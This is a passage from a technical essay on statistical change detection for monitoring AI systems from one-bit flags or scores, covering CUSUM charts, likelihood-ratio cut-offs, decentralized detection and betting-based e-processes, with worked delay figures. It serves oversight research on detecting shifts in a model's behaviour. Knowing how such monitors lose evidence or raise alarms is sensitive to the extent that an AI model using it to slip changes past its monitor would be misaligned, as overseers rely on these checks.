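Pensia and colleagues give an extreme example with three possible observations. Applied to an AI system's outputs, one kind of answer might never occur before the change and make up 1% of answers afterwards, while two ordinary kinds go from half the answers each to 48% and 51%. Scheffé's test flags every kind that has become more common. The flag rate then rises from 50% to 52%, and by the simple formula the monitor needs about 20,000 outputs to detect the change. If the monitor flags only the new kind, the first flag shows that the behaviour has changed, after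 about 100 outputs. Scheffé's test needs more outputs because it puts a rare, decisive observation in the same category as a common one that is almost worthless as evidence.

### Cutting on the likelihood ratio

The best way to divide observations into two groups is to rank them by likelihood ratio and split the ranking at a threshold. Tsitsiklis (1993), in *Extremal properties of likelihood-ratio quantizers*, proved that such quantisers are optimal for a very broad class of problems, including those with more than two hypotheses.

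For a flag and two known distributions, the result follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If the share of outputs flagged before the change is fixed, flagging those with the highest likelihood ratios maximizes the flag rate after the change. The KL divergence increases as this later rate rises further above the baseline rate, so the same choice also gives the shortest delay. The only remaining choice is how many outputs to flag.

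Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, in *On optimal quantization rules for some problems in sequential decentralized detection*, give an example in which quantisers differ greatly in how much evidence they keep. The three possible observations have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1999 and 0.0001 before the change and one third each after it, so their likelihood ratios are about 0.42, 1.67 and 3,333. Flagging only the third observation keeps 94% of the evidence, while flagging the second and third keeps 20%. Flagging only the second keeps 2%, and it isn't a cut on the likelihood ratio, because it groups the observations with the lowest and highest ratios.

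If the aim were to confirm that nothing had changed, flagging the second and third together would be slightly better than flagging the third alone, because evidence for the baseline would build up at 0.46 nats per output instead of 0.40. A sequential test has to balance both aims, and Nguyen and colleagues used the example to show that keeping one quantiser throughout such a test is not always optimal. For a change monitor, the rate at which evidence builds up after the change determines the detection delay to first order, so flagging the third alone is clearly better.

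In the normal example, the likelihood ratio rises with the score, so a cut-off on the score is also a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. This isn't true if the scores spread out, for example if their mean stays at 0 while their variance doubles from 1 to 2. Very low scores are then as suspicious as very high ones, so a flag should cover both. Fauß, Stein and Poor (2021), in *On Optimal Quantization in Sequential Detection*, apply their quantiser to the absolute value of the observation in this case. By the simple formula, detecting the change takes about 105 outputs with the full score, about 179 with the best flag on the absolute value, and about 372 with the best ordinary cut-off. Some changes do not show up at all in the flags from a given cut-off.

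By 1995, engineers understood well how much performance even the best one-bit detector loses when a signal is added to noise, but they understood other cases much less well. Willett and Swaszek (1995), in *On the Performance Degradation from One-Bit Quantized Detection*, found a lower bound on the efficiency of an optimised one-bit detector compared with one that has the original data. They measured efficiency with the Chernoff exponent, the rate at which the error probability of the best fixed-size test falls as data accumulate. They also used a one-bit detector's performance to bound how much better a full-data detector with the same false-alarm rate could be. Neither result is about sequential monitoring, but an operator who has kept only flags faces the same question of how much better detection could have been with the discarded scores.

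Pensia and colleagues later gave a tighter bound for fixed-size tests. If a test on the original data needs n observations, a test on the best one-bit summary needs at most a constant times n log n. The older bound, from Scheffé's test, allowed the number to grow as the square of n. Some pairs of distributions do need on the order of n log n observations, so the 64% from the normal case is not a general guarantee.

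Their analysis also gives a reason to consider Scheffé's test, which still works when the true distributions differ somewhat from the assumed ones. The optimal quantiser can fail if that difference is too large. This matters when monitoring an AI system because the operator has to guess the distribution after the change.

### What a few more levels recover

A monitor that can't keep full scores might still keep more than one bit per output. *Multiple Parameter Estimation With Quantized Channel Output* (Mezghani, Antreich and Nossek, 2010) gives a formula for the share of evidence that any set of cut-offs keeps when the shift is small. The share is a sum over the levels between cut-offs, where each level contributes the squared difference between the normal density at its two edges, divided by the level's baseline probability.

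The table shows the best that the formula allows, with approximate delays for the running example by log T / D.

| Levels kept | Best cut-offs for a small shift | Share of evidence kept | Delay for a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 64% | 203 |
| 3 | −0.61 and 0.61 | 81% | 159 |
| 4 | −0.98, 0 and 0.98 | 88% | 146 |
| 8 | seven, closest together near 0 | 97% | 134 |
| Full score | – | 100% | 129 |

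Mezghani and colleagues report a lower figure for four levels, 83%, with outer cut-offs at about ±0.70. Their own formula gives 86% with those cut-offs, and 88%, the figure in the table, with outer cut-offs at ±0.98.

Three levels recover almost half of what a single cut-off loses, and eight recover about nine tenths. According to *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation* (2013), the loss eventually falls with the square of the number of levels, so doubling them divides the loss by four. That approximation becomes accurate at about 16 levels, and going from four to eight divides the loss by about 3.4. According to the same paper, evenly spaced levels are only slightly worse than the best ones for normally distributed data.

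Fauß and colleagues found much the same for sequential tests. They tested for a shift of one standard deviation with both error rates at 1%. When there was no shift, the test on the full data needed 9.3 observations on average to reach a decision. Tests with fixed quantisers needed 14.3 with two levels, 11.3 with three and 10.4 with four.

These gains depend on where the cut-offs are. A scale of four severity levels, like the one Microsoft's filter returns, would keep 88% of the evidence about a small general shift only if ordinary outputs were spread across all four. If the cut-offs are instead at 2, 2.5 and 3, almost 98% of ordinary outputs fall in the lowest level, and the delay in the running example is about 540 outputs, compared with 557 for a single cut-off at 2. The difference is small because the two extra cut-offs only separate the few scores above 2.

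Adding one cut-off in the middle of the distribution helps far more. A monitor with cut-offs at 0.4 and 2.33 detects the general shift after about 184 outputs and the doubling of the tail after about 4,100. This monitor is better than any single cut-off for the general shift and as good as the full score for the tail change. Reviewers could still read only the outputs above 2.33.

### Using each flag as it arrives

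Many monitors receive only flags, so they have no choice of quantiser. Reynolds and Stoumbos (1999), in *A CUSUM chart for monitoring a proportion when inspecting continuously*, studied the equivalent situation in factories, where inspectors sort every item into one of two categories, such as defective or sound. The usual method was a Shewhart chart called a p-chart, which groups the items into samples and plots the proportion of defective items in each. Reynolds and Stoumbos instead applied Page's CUSUM to the individual items. Their Bernoulli CUSUM is the sum we used earlier for a doubled flag rate.

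Reynolds and Stoumbos showed that the chart detects changes substantially faster than a p-chart. It is also better than a CUSUM that waits for each sample to finish. They gave a fairly simple way to set the alarm level, using the same type of correction as in the running example's table. They also showed that the chart is equivalent to one that counts the items between consecutive defects. This is because the sum rises only at a flag, so an alarm can come only at a flag, and a monitor can wait until then to subtract for all the unflagged outputs since the previous flag.

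A Bernoulli CUSUM has the largest advantage over a p-chart when each sample contains little evidence. The service described earlier has 500 outputs a day and a baseline flag rate of 1%. If its operator judges each day separately and wants roughly one false alarm per eight million outputs, the alarm threshold has to be 16 flags in a day. After the flag rate doubles, about one day in 21 reaches that threshold, so the average delay is about three weeks. A Bernoulli CUSUM with one false alarm per ten million outputs needs about 2,400 outputs, or five days, to detect the same change. Most of this gain comes from carrying evidence over from one day to the next, and a CUSUM updated with daily totals would be less than a day slower.

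Daily totals are a far worse substitute for individual flags when traffic is heavy. A service with 100,000 outputs a day produces 2,400 outputs in about 35 minutes, but an operator who sees only the daily total has to wait until midnight. The total also doesn't show the order of the flags. If the flag rate doubles at 11 p.m., the last hour has about 83 flags instead of 42, which is usually enough to trigger the Bernoulli CUSUM. But the day's total is about 1,042 instead of 1,000, which is well within its ordinary variation.

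*A general approach to modeling CUSUM charts for a proportion* (2000) compares the Bernoulli CUSUM with a binomial CUSUM, which is updated only after each sample of n items. During normal operation, the Bernoulli CUSUM keeps returning to zero, so it is never far below the alarm level. The binomial version can't return to zero during a sample, so ordinary outputs from before a change offset the evidence from later outputs in the same sample, which is also a disadvantage if n is large. With daily totals from the larger service and a sum tuned to a doubled flag rate, the changed system has to run for about eleven hours of a day before that day's total favours a change. If the rate doubles after about 1 p.m., the alarm usually comes at the second midnight instead of the first. The delay therefore ranges from about 11 to about 35 hours, with an average of about 23 hours over all times of day.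 Tuning the sum to a smaller increase would shorten the delay, but the operator would still have to wait for the day to end.

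## Moving the cut-off and summarising later, 1993 to 2026

The losses calculated so far are for a monitor that compares every score with the same cut-off and then discards the score. The monitor could instead move the cut-off as flags come in, or a program running next to the classifier could add up the evidence in the scores and send a bit only occasionally. Engineers studied both ideas for sensor networks, in which small devices save power by sending a few bits to a central computer called the fusion center. In an AI system, the classifier corresponds to the sensor and the operator's monitor to the fusion center.

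### The conjecture that one cut-off is enough

In 1993, Veeravalli and colleagues sorted these networks into five cases, according to what each sensor remembers and what feedback it gets from the center. A plain stream of flags belongs to their Case A, in which sensors have no memory and get no feedback. Tsitsiklis had shown that each quantiser should apply its cut-off to the likelihood ratio, but not whether the cut-off should be the same for every observation. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final decision, is the usual tool for such questions, but it doesn't work for Case A. Veeravalli and colleagues therefore suggested considering only stationary rules, which treat every observation alike, and conjectured that these might be optimal. The observations are independent and have the same distribution, so there is no obvious reason for the fifth to need a different cut-off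 from the first.

Nguyen and colleagues disproved the conjecture in 2006 with the three-valued example from the previous section, in which the third value is extremely rare under the first distribution and all three are equally likely under the second. The tester must decide which distribution is true, and initially gives the second a probability of 8%. Each observation costs 0.01 and a wrong decision costs 1. There are only three ways to turn three values into a flag, and the table gives the average cost of the best test with each.

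| Rule | Values flagged | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | Second and third | 0.0567 |
| B | Third only | 0.0532 |
| C | Second only | 0.0800 |
| A for the first observation, then B | – | 0.0528 |

Rule C is useless here, because choosing the first distribution without taking any observations gives the same average loss, 0.08. B is the best stationary rule, but switching from A to B after one observation lowers the average loss by a little less than 1%.

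Recomputing the example shows that the saving comes from using A to decide how long to keep looking for the rare third value, which B is much better at recognising. With B alone, the best plan is to take up to three observations and choose the second distribution as soon as a flag appears. If the first observation goes through A and gets no flag, the second distribution becomes so unlikely that only one more observation is worth taking. If A flags it, up to six more are worth taking.

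The underlying reason is that KL divergence is asymmetric. If the second distribution is true, evidence for it accumulates at 2.43 nats per observation with B and only 0.51 with A, but if the first is true, A is slightly faster, as the previous section showed. When observations are very cheap, the average cost of the best test is proportional to

π0/D0 + π1/D1,

where π0 and π1 are the prior probabilities of the two distributions, and D0 and D1 are the rates at which evidence accumulates when each is true. A tester who alternates between A and B gets the average of their two rates in both places. Since the cost depends on the reciprocals of the rates, averaging the rates is cheaper than averaging the costs. In this example, alternating beats both A and B when the second distribution has a prior probability between about 10% and 37%, and the saving is about 4% at best.

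Whoever reads the flags has to know the order of the rules. Nguyen and colleagues proved that picking a rule at random for each observation, without reporting which one was picked, is always worse than some fixed rotation. They also found that moving the cut-off can still help when several sensors report at once. Their proof covers a finite set of rules, and they left open whether it extends to an infinite set, such as all possible cut-offs on a continuous score.

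Wang and Mei (2010), in *Asymptotic Optimality Theory For Decentralized Sequential Multihypothesis Testing Problems*, built tests that exploit the asymmetry. Their tests first reach a preliminary decision, then switch each sensor to the quantiser that suits that decision. With three or more hypotheses, the best quantiser for the second stage may have to be a random mixture of several.

All of this concerns tests that must confirm either of two answers, whereas a change monitor's delay depends to first order only on D1. Nguyen and colleagues cite a result by Yajun Mei that fits the monitor's case. If only the test's average length under one of the distributions matters, a single fixed quantiser is enough as errors become rare. The conjecture is therefore close to true for a monitor that knows what change to expect, although it is false for tests.

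### Letting the evidence choose the next cut-off

A fixed rotation of cut-offs does not depend on earlier flags. Fauß and colleagues worked out the best possible test when the quantiser can change after every observation in response to earlier results. The best cut-offs depend on those results only through the current likelihood ratio. A computer can therefore calculate them in advance for a range of ratios, and the detector can look them up before each observation.

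The best cut-offs change near the end of a test. Suppose the scores may have shifted by one standard deviation, and the accumulated evidence is just short of the level for deciding that they haven't. Any score below 0.5 would then end the test, however far below it is. The best quantiser therefore puts all those scores in one group and uses its remaining levels to divide the scores that would keep the test going.

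When a test is far from a decision, a single observation is unlikely to end it. The best cut-offs then barely depend on the evidence so far, and they approach fixed values as the allowed error rates shrink towards zero. Fauß and colleagues therefore expected moving cut-offs to help most in short and medium-length tests. Their first example, a shift of one standard deviation in the mean, supports this. The table shows the average number of observations when there is no shift.

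| Levels | Both error rates | Fixed cut-offs | Moving cut-offs | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5.64 | 5.56 | 3.78 |
| 3 | 10% | 4.58 | 4.43 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 1% | 14.26 | 14.19 | 9.28 |
| 3 | 1% | 11.34 | 11.18 | 9.28 |

The largest saving in the table is 3.4%, with three levels and the looser error rates. With two levels and 1% errors, the saving is 0.5%. Adding a third fixed level saves far more than moving a single cut-off.

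Their second example, the doubled variance mentioned earlier, uses a three-level quantiser. They measured a combined penalty of 1 for each observation and 1,000 for a wrong decision. Moving the cut-offs reduced this penalty from 55.94 to 55.62. They concluded that the gains are marginal unless the test is short and the quantiser has few levels, and that computing the best cut-offs can be slow and numerically unstable. A change monitor limited to one false alarm per ten million outputs needs far more evidence than any of these tests, so it should gain even less from moving the cut-offs.

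### When the change is unknown

Xie and Cardone studied change monitors with moving cut-offs. Their lower bound relies on the fact that, after the change, no cut-off the monitor picks for the next output can give a flag with a higher average log likelihood ratio than the best cut-off would. The sum of these ratios therefore can't rise faster, on average, than if the monitor had used the best cut-off throughout. If the change is known in advance, the operator might as well find the best cut-off once and keep it.

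Moving the cut-off helps because operators rarely know in advance what change will occur. If the operator chooses the best cut-off for a shift of three standard deviations but the actual shift is half a standard deviation, the simple formula gives a delay of about 1,030 outputs, compared with 203 for the best cut-off. If the operator instead prepares for the small shift and the large one occurs, the delay rises from about 6 outputs to about 16, which hardly matters in practice. A fixed cut-off near the middle of the distribution is therefore a reasonable choice for a general shift of unknown size, and an adaptive method has to perform better than that to be worth using.

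Xie and Cardone's method, AQuTe-CUSUM (Adaptive-Quantization-Threshold CUSUM), assumes that scores follow a family of distributions with one unknown parameter, such as normal distributions with an unknown mean. The parameter's baseline value is known, and the operator specifies a range of values it might take after a change. This range must not include the baseline.

Before each new output, the monitor looks back at the last w flags and the cut-offs that produced them. It finds the parameter value in the permitted range that makes those flags most probable. It then calculates which cut-off would give the largest KL divergence if that estimate were correct, and applies this cut-off to the next score. When the flag arrives, the monitor updates its sum S by the rule

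new S = max(0, S) + log(probability of the flag under the estimate / probability under the baseline).

It raises an alarm when S reaches the alarm level. The flag then replaces the oldest one in the window, and the process repeats.

An alarm level of log T still guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least T, however poor the estimates are. This is because the monitor fixes the estimate and the cut-off before the next flag arrives, so the likelihood ratio of that flag averages exactly 1 under the baseline, and the earlier argument for the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure applies. Poor estimates do, however, make the monitor slower to detect a change.

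The delay result requires stronger assumptions. The scores must be independent, and the probability of a flag must not be close to 0 or 1 at any permitted cut-off. Each flag must also carry some information about the parameter, and a single best cut-off must lie strictly inside the permitted range. Under these and some smoothness conditions, Xie and Cardone proved that the worst-case delay approaches log T / D as T grows, where D is the KL divergence at the best cut-off. To first order, this matches the delay of a monitor designed with the change known in advance.

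This proof requires a window that grows without limit but more slowly than log T. For one false alarm per ten million outputs, log T is only 16, so a window much shorter than that can hardly be long. In Xie and Cardone's simulations with normal and Poisson data, the delay grew with log T at a similar rate to the delay of a CUSUM designed for the true change, especially with a window of about ten. But an estimate from ten flags is rough: in the running example, its standard error would be about 0.4, almost as large as the 0.5 shift it is meant to measure. A window of a hundred would reduce the error to about 0.13, but filling it with new outputs would take half as long as the best fixed cut-off takes to detect the change.

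Xie and Cardone also show that a badly chosen cut-off can make the flags uninformative. If scores are normal with a mean of 0 and only their variance changes, a cut-off at 0 flags half of them both before and after the change. If the mean and variance are both unknown, flags from one fixed cut-off can't determine both, so the monitor needs several cut-offs. An operator worried about both a general shift and a growing tail has this problem of two unknowns, which the theorem doesn't cover because it allows only one unknown parameter.

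Moving the cut-off also creates a practical problem if the same cut-off decides what human reviewers read, because it changes their workload and the meaning of a flag. The operator could avoid this by producing a second flag purely for monitoring. Xie and Cardone leave for future work the case where the cut-off can move only in small steps or only occasionally.

### Adding up the evidence before sending a bit

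Even with a moving cut-off, each flag depends on a single score. A program with direct access to the scores can do better by keeping a running sum of their log likelihood ratios. In the simplest version, it runs the CUSUM on the full scores and sends one bit when it raises an alarm. Sending only one bit doesn't weaken the CUSUM, but the operator learns nothing before the alarm and can't combine the result with evidence from elsewhere.

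In 2005, Mei proposed a scheme in which each sensor runs its own CUSUM on its raw measurements and sends a 1 whenever the sum is above a local level. Messages are rare if nothing has changed. The fusion center raises an alarm when all the sensors send a 1 at the same time. According to *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System* (2014), as false alarms become very rare, the scheme reaches the same lower bound on delay as a monitor with all the raw data. The paper proposes a related algorithm, DE-All, which also sends only binary digits and reaches the bound.

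At realistic false-alarm rates, Mei's scheme can detect a change more slowly than a CUSUM on ordinary one-bit flags, especially with many sensors. Fellouris and Moustakides (2012) note this in *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection* and credit the finding to Mei and to Tartakovsky and Veeravalli. One likely reason is that the sums fluctuate separately, so the center may have to wait for all of them to be high at once.

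Fellouris and Moustakides preferred a scheme in which each sensor adds up log likelihood ratios from zero until the sum reaches an upper or lower level. The sensor then sends one bit to show which level the sum reached, and starts again from zero. In effect, it runs Wald's sequential test over and over. The fusion center treats each bit as an observation and runs a CUSUM on the bits.

Suppose we apply this to the running example, with local levels at +2 and −2. By the same type of approximation as before, the local sum takes about 15 outputs on average to reach one of the levels. About 9% of the messages are 1s before the change and about 91% after it, so each message carries a log likelihood ratio of about +2.3 or −2.3. The magnitude is slightly more than 2 because the sum usually lands a little past the level.

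The operator's CUSUM goes up one step for each 1 and down one step for each 0, but never below zero. If the alarm sounds at six steps, the mean time to false alarm is about 19 million outputs, longer than the ten million we required.

| What the operator's monitor receives | Messages per day at 100,000 outputs | Corrected delay in outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Every score | 100,000 numbers | 104 |
| A flag for every output, best fixed cut-off | 100,000 bits | 160 |
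| A bit when the local sum reaches +2 or −2 | about 6,700 bits | about 110 |

The operator receives one fifteenth as many bits as with ordinary flags but detects the change much sooner. This is consistent with Xie and Cardone's lower bound, which covers only bits that come from comparing a single score with a cut-off. Here, each bit draws on about 15 scores.

Grouping the scores isn't enough by itself. If the program always added up exactly 15 scores and compared the total with the best possible cut-off, the resulting bit would still keep only about 64% of the evidence, because the total could fall almost anywhere and the bit would show only which side of the cut-off it was on. A program that waits for the sum to reach a level always reports when the sum is close to +2 or −2, so the bit gives the sum almost exactly. It loses only the distance by which the sum passed the level, and in this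 example it keeps about 98% of the evidence.

Fellouris and Moustakides make the same comparison for sensors that report on a fixed schedule. If those sensors report less often but use the same number of bits per message, each message must cover a wider range of totals, so the errors grow. With level-triggered reports, the typical overshoot hardly depends on how far apart the levels are.

Fellouris and Moustakides (2009), in *Decentralized Sequential Hypothesis Testing using Asynchronous Communication*, had already analysed the scheme for Wald's problem of choosing between two hypotheses. Hussain, an engineer, had introduced it without proving that it was efficient. Fellouris and Moustakides started with a signal that varies continuously, so that the sum can't jump past a level. The center can then work out from each bit exactly how much evidence the sensor has gathered, and the only errors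 come from evidence not yet reported. However strict the error rates, the test needs at most a fixed amount more evidence than a test with access to all the data.

Their 2012 paper proves the equivalent result for change detection. In continuous time, the extra evidence needed is at most four times the number of sensors times the largest local level. This bound is loose. For one sensor with levels at ±2, it is 8 nats, about half our alarm level of 16.1, but the actual loss in the running example is less than 1 nat.

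When data arrive as separate observations, each message has a small overshoot error, and these errors accumulate. Raising the local levels reduces the number of messages and therefore the errors, but reports of a change then reach the center later. The best compromise is a local level that grows with the square root of log T. The ratio of the delay to the best possible delay then approaches 1 as false alarms become rarer, though the difference between the two delays may keep growing. The remedy is to use two or three bits for each message so that it also gives the rough size of the overshoot.

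The 2009 simulations show how much the overshoot matters. Fellouris and Moustakides simulated two sensors, sampling a continuous signal once per unit of time and then ten times as often. With more frequent sampling, each observation adds less to the sum, so overshoots are smaller. The test came noticeably closer to the best possible one, while the sensors sent messages about as often as before. Mei's scheme for the same problem improved little. A local level of 2 beat a level of 1 only when the allowed error rates were small enough.

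To use this approach, an operator needs a program that receives every raw score, stores one running sum between outputs, and has the score distributions from before and after the change. An auditor who receives only flags can't use it, because adding up flags locally can't recover the information the cut-off removed. It could suit a provider that has agreed not to keep customers' data, since the running sum reveals very little about any single conversation. But the program weighs each score according to one expected change, so anyone who later wanted to check for a different change would need a log of the full scores rather than the program's messages.

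### Combining several monitors

An operator with several one-bit monitors can combine them. If the monitors are independent, their log likelihood ratios add, and so do their KL divergences. Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that with fixed quantisers, the fusion centre's task is an ordinary change-detection problem in which each observation is a set of flags.

Suppose three servers run the same model on separate traffic, and each has a classifier with a cut-off at 0.4. If all three change at once in the way the running example describes, each round of three outputs provides about 0.24 nats. By the simple formula, a single CUSUM on all the flags detects the change after about 67 rounds, compared with 203 for one server. Detection takes the same total number of outputs in both cases, so it is faster only because there is three times as much traffic to examine.

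The operator could instead run a separate CUSUM on each server and respond to the first alarm. Because any of the three monitors can raise a false alarm, each alarm level has to rise by log 3 to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same. The first alarm would then come after roughly 150 rounds, more than twice as many as with the combined sum.

If only one of the three servers changes, the result reverses. Its flags push the combined sum up by 0.080 per round, but the two unchanged servers together pull it down by 0.154. The sum therefore tends to fall, and the change could go unnoticed for a very long time. Responding to the first alarm still detects the change after about 216 rounds. *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection* (2008) proves that this rule is asymptotically optimal for detecting the first change when independent sensors can change at different, unknown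 times.

Developers often introduce updates gradually, so a change may well reach some servers before others. Kurt and Wang (2017), in *Multi-Sensor Sequential Change Detection with Unknown Change Propagation Pattern*, study sensors that change one after another in an unknown order. They note that responding to the first alarm can waste evidence from the second and third sensors to change. One compromise in the work they review is to add up the sensors' separate CUSUMs, which can't go below zero, so unchanged sensors can't cancel evidence from the others. Another version removes more of the noise by ignoring any sensor whose sum is below a set level. Kurt and Wang also report that sending quantised local sums generally works better than sending local decisions. In their simulations, level-triggered messages led to better detection than regularly timed ones for the same amount of communication.

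Scores from several classifiers run on the same output won't be independent, because the classifiers all respond to the same text and those trained on similar data are likely to make similar mistakes. Suppose each classifier's scores shift by half a standard deviation and any two classifiers have a correlation of 0.5. The full scores from K classifiers then provide K / (1 + 0.5 × (K − 1)) times as much evidence as those from one. That is 1.5 times as much for three classifiers and 1.8 times as much for ten, and it stays below twice as much however many are added.

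Flags are less strongly correlated than the scores behind them, because each cut-off discards some information, and the loss differs between classifiers. With cut-offs at 0, a correlation of 0.5 between scores becomes one third between flags. For small shifts, three such flags provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The operator can account for the correlation by treating the three flags as a single observation with eight possible patterns and estimating from past traffic how often each pattern occurs. These baseline frequencies are easy to estimate, but the operator still has to guess how a shift would change them.

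Ignoring the overlap causes false alarms. In the extreme case, three classifiers always agree, and an operator who treats them as independent counts the same evidence three times. With cut-offs at 0.4 and an alarm level of 16.1, the operator would expect at most one false alarm per ten million outputs. The actual rate would be about one in 4,000, or roughly one an hour for a service with 100,000 outputs a day.

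## Testing without knowing the distributions, 2021 to 2026

The delays calculated so far assume that the operator knows the distributions before and after the change. Operators of AI systems actually estimate the baseline from past outputs and have to guess how a changed model will behave. Statisticians have worked on both problems for decades, and methods published since 2021 limit false alarms with far fewer assumptions.

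### Two unknown numbers

Changes are simpler to model in binary flags than in scores. A score distribution can change in mean, spread or shape, and a likelihood ratio needs the full distribution before and after the change. If the flags are independent, the only unknowns are the probability of a flag before the change and the probability after it, but an error in either can seriously impair detection.

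Suppose an operator estimates the baseline from 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are flagged. The standard error of the estimated 1% is about 0.1 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 1.1% and might be 1.2%. The operator sets up a CUSUM to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, with an alarm level of 10.1, which should give one false alarm per ten million outputs. If the true baseline is 1.1%, a false alarm occurs about every 1.3 million outputs on average. If it is 1.2%, one occurs about every 230,000, so a service with 100,000 outputs a day gets a false alarm every two or three days instead of every 100 days. Overestimating the baseline slows detection. If the true rate is 0.9% and doubles to 1.8%, the CUSUM rises about 36% more slowly than it would at 2%. Estimating the baseline from 250,000 outputs would reduce the standard error to 0.02 percentage points.

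A wrong guess about the size of the change can delay the alarm. A CUSUM tuned to a rise from 1% to 2% drifts upwards only when the true flag rate is above about 1.44%. If the rate settles at 1.3%, the sum tends to fall, and only a chance cluster of flags can trigger the alarm. With the alarm level at 10.1, detection takes about 60,000 outputs on average. A CUSUM tuned to a rise to 1.3%, with the same mean time to false alarm, takes about 17,000.

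One answer is to tune the monitor to the smallest change worth reporting. In *Non-Parametric Quickest Detection of a Change in the Mean*, Liang and Veeravalli (2021) assume a known baseline and observations between 0 and 1. About the distribution after the change, they assume only that its mean is at least some chosen value. They show that, as false alarms become rarer, a CUSUM designed for the least favourable such distribution achieves the smallest worst-case delay. That distribution is the baseline reweighted so that its mean equals the chosen value. For flags, the mean is the flag rate. By the simple formula, a CUSUM tuned to a rate of 1.5% detects a rise to 2% after about 5,100 outputs, compared with 4,100 for one tuned to 2%.

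Liang and Veeravalli also give a simpler test for small changes in a score. The monitor takes each score, subtracts the midpoint between the baseline mean and the smallest mean that matters, and adds the result to a running sum, which it resets to zero whenever the sum would go negative. The operator needs to know only the baseline mean to compute this sum, and the variance to set the alarm level. In the running example, where the mean rises from 0 to 0.5, this monitor is the same as the CUSUM on full scores, because the normal log likelihood ratio is proportional to x − 0.25.

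### Betting on the next flag

A more general approach treats the test as a gambling game. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each output, divides all of it between "flag" and "no flag". The baseline flag rate sets the odds. If it is 1%, each unit staked on "flag" returns 100 units when the output is flagged, and each unit staked on "no flag" returns 1/0.99 units when it isn't. While the baseline holds, no split makes a profit on average.

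A bettor who suspects that the rate has risen to 2% stakes 2% of their wealth on a flag and 98% on no flag. A flag then doubles the wealth, and an unflagged output multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. These factors are the likelihood ratios from Wald's test, so the logarithm of the wealth is the test's running sum. The gambling description is useful because the bettor can change the stakes after every output, for any reason based on past outputs, and the game stays fair.

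*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses such a game to compare two models and describes each wager as a purchase. The bettor buys a statistic at its expected value under the baseline, and the bettor's wealth is then multiplied by the ratio of the actual value to that price. Statisticians call the wealth an e-process if, under the baseline, its average when the bettor stops cannot exceed 1, whatever the stopping rule.

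High wealth is evidence against the baseline. If the baseline holds, Ville's inequality says the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20, and let c be the chance of that happening. Those cases contribute at least 20 × c to the average final wealth, which can't exceed 1, so c is at most 1/20. An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 can therefore check after every output and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

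How quickly the wealth grows after a change depends on the stakes. If the true flag rate is q and the bettor stakes a fraction b on a flag, the average growth in the logarithm of the wealth is

KL divergence of q from the baseline − KL divergence of q from b.

The second term is zero only if b equals q, so the best wager is the true flag rate, and the wealth then grows at the rate of the KL divergence. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for any sequence of scores, including dependent ones: no e-process grows faster on average, on a logarithmic scale, than the likelihood ratio. The table compares different wagers when the flag rate has risen from 1% to 2%.

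| Share staked on a flag | Effect of a flag | Effect of no flag | Growth in nats per output | Outputs to reach a wealth of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | × 1.2 | × 0.998 | 0.0017 | 1,800 |
| 1.5% | × 1.5 | × 0.995 | 0.0031 | 950 |
| 2% | × 2 | × 0.990 | 0.0039 | 765 |
| 3% | × 3 | × 0.980 | 0.0020 | 1,520 |
| 4% | × 4 | × 0.970 | −0.0024 | wealth shrinks |

Staking too much is riskier than staking too little. The bettor who expects 4% of outputs to be flagged is right that flags have become more common, but the losses on the 98 unflagged outputs in every hundred exceed the winnings on the two flagged ones.

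### The price of not knowing

A bettor who doesn't know the new flag rate can divide the initial wealth equally among ten smaller bettors, each with a different guess. Their total is always at least a tenth of what the best of them would have had by starting with all the money. If one of them guesses 2%, the total reaches 20 after at most about 1,350 outputs by the simple formula, instead of 765. Dividing the wealth raises the evidence needed by log 10, or 2.3 nats, however long the test lasts. A monitor with an alarm level of 16.1 already needs about seven times that much evidence, so using ten guesses lengthens its delay by about 14%.

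The bettor can also estimate the new rate from earlier flags and bet accordingly, as in Xie and Cardone's AQuTe-CUSUM. Early estimates are poor, so the bettor's wealth grows slowly at first.

The odds can allow for uncertainty about the baseline. If 10,000 past outputs suggest a rate of 1%, the operator can set the odds as if it were 1.2%, two standard errors higher. Any bet on more flags than 1.2% then breaks even on average if the true rate is 1.2% and loses money if it is lower. The false-alarm guarantee therefore holds even if the rate varies, as long as the chance of a flag, given everything so far, never exceeds 1.2%. This margin slows detection, and a rise to 2% now takes about 1,330 outputs to produce a wealth of 20. With the more accurate estimate from 250,000 outputs, the operator could set the odds at 1.04% using the same margin of two standard errors, and detection would take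 about 850 outputs.

There is still a roughly 2% chance that the true baseline is above even the cautious limit. The operator has to add this to the bet's 5% chance of a false alarm. Running the test longer or restarting it doesn't reduce the 2%, because every new bet uses the same wrong odds.

For scores, the likelihood ratio may be an estimate, and then Ville's inequality no longer applies. Sadhuka and colleagues address this problem for agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps. Their method stops attempts that look likely to fail, using a separate model's score for each step. They train classifiers on past attempts to estimate the likelihood ratio, then compute the estimated ratio on other attempts that succeeded and record its highest value in each. They set the alarm level from these values, so the limit on false alarms holds even if the estimate is poor, though the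 method then misses more failures.

To be 95% confident that at most 1% of successful attempts will set off the alarm, the operator needs at least 299 successful attempts, by Sadhuka and colleagues' formula. With fewer, their procedure sets the alarm level to infinity, so it never raises an alarm. A service that treated each day's traffic as one attempt would need 299 independent days without a change, and developers would replace most language models before then.

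### Never, or not too often

The bettor's 5% limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The earlier sections used the mean time to false alarm, which limits how often false alarms occur. Papers often write α for both. If α is 0.05, a test with the first guarantee has at least a 95% chance of running forever without a false alarm, while a change monitor with the second may raise one every 20 outputs on average.

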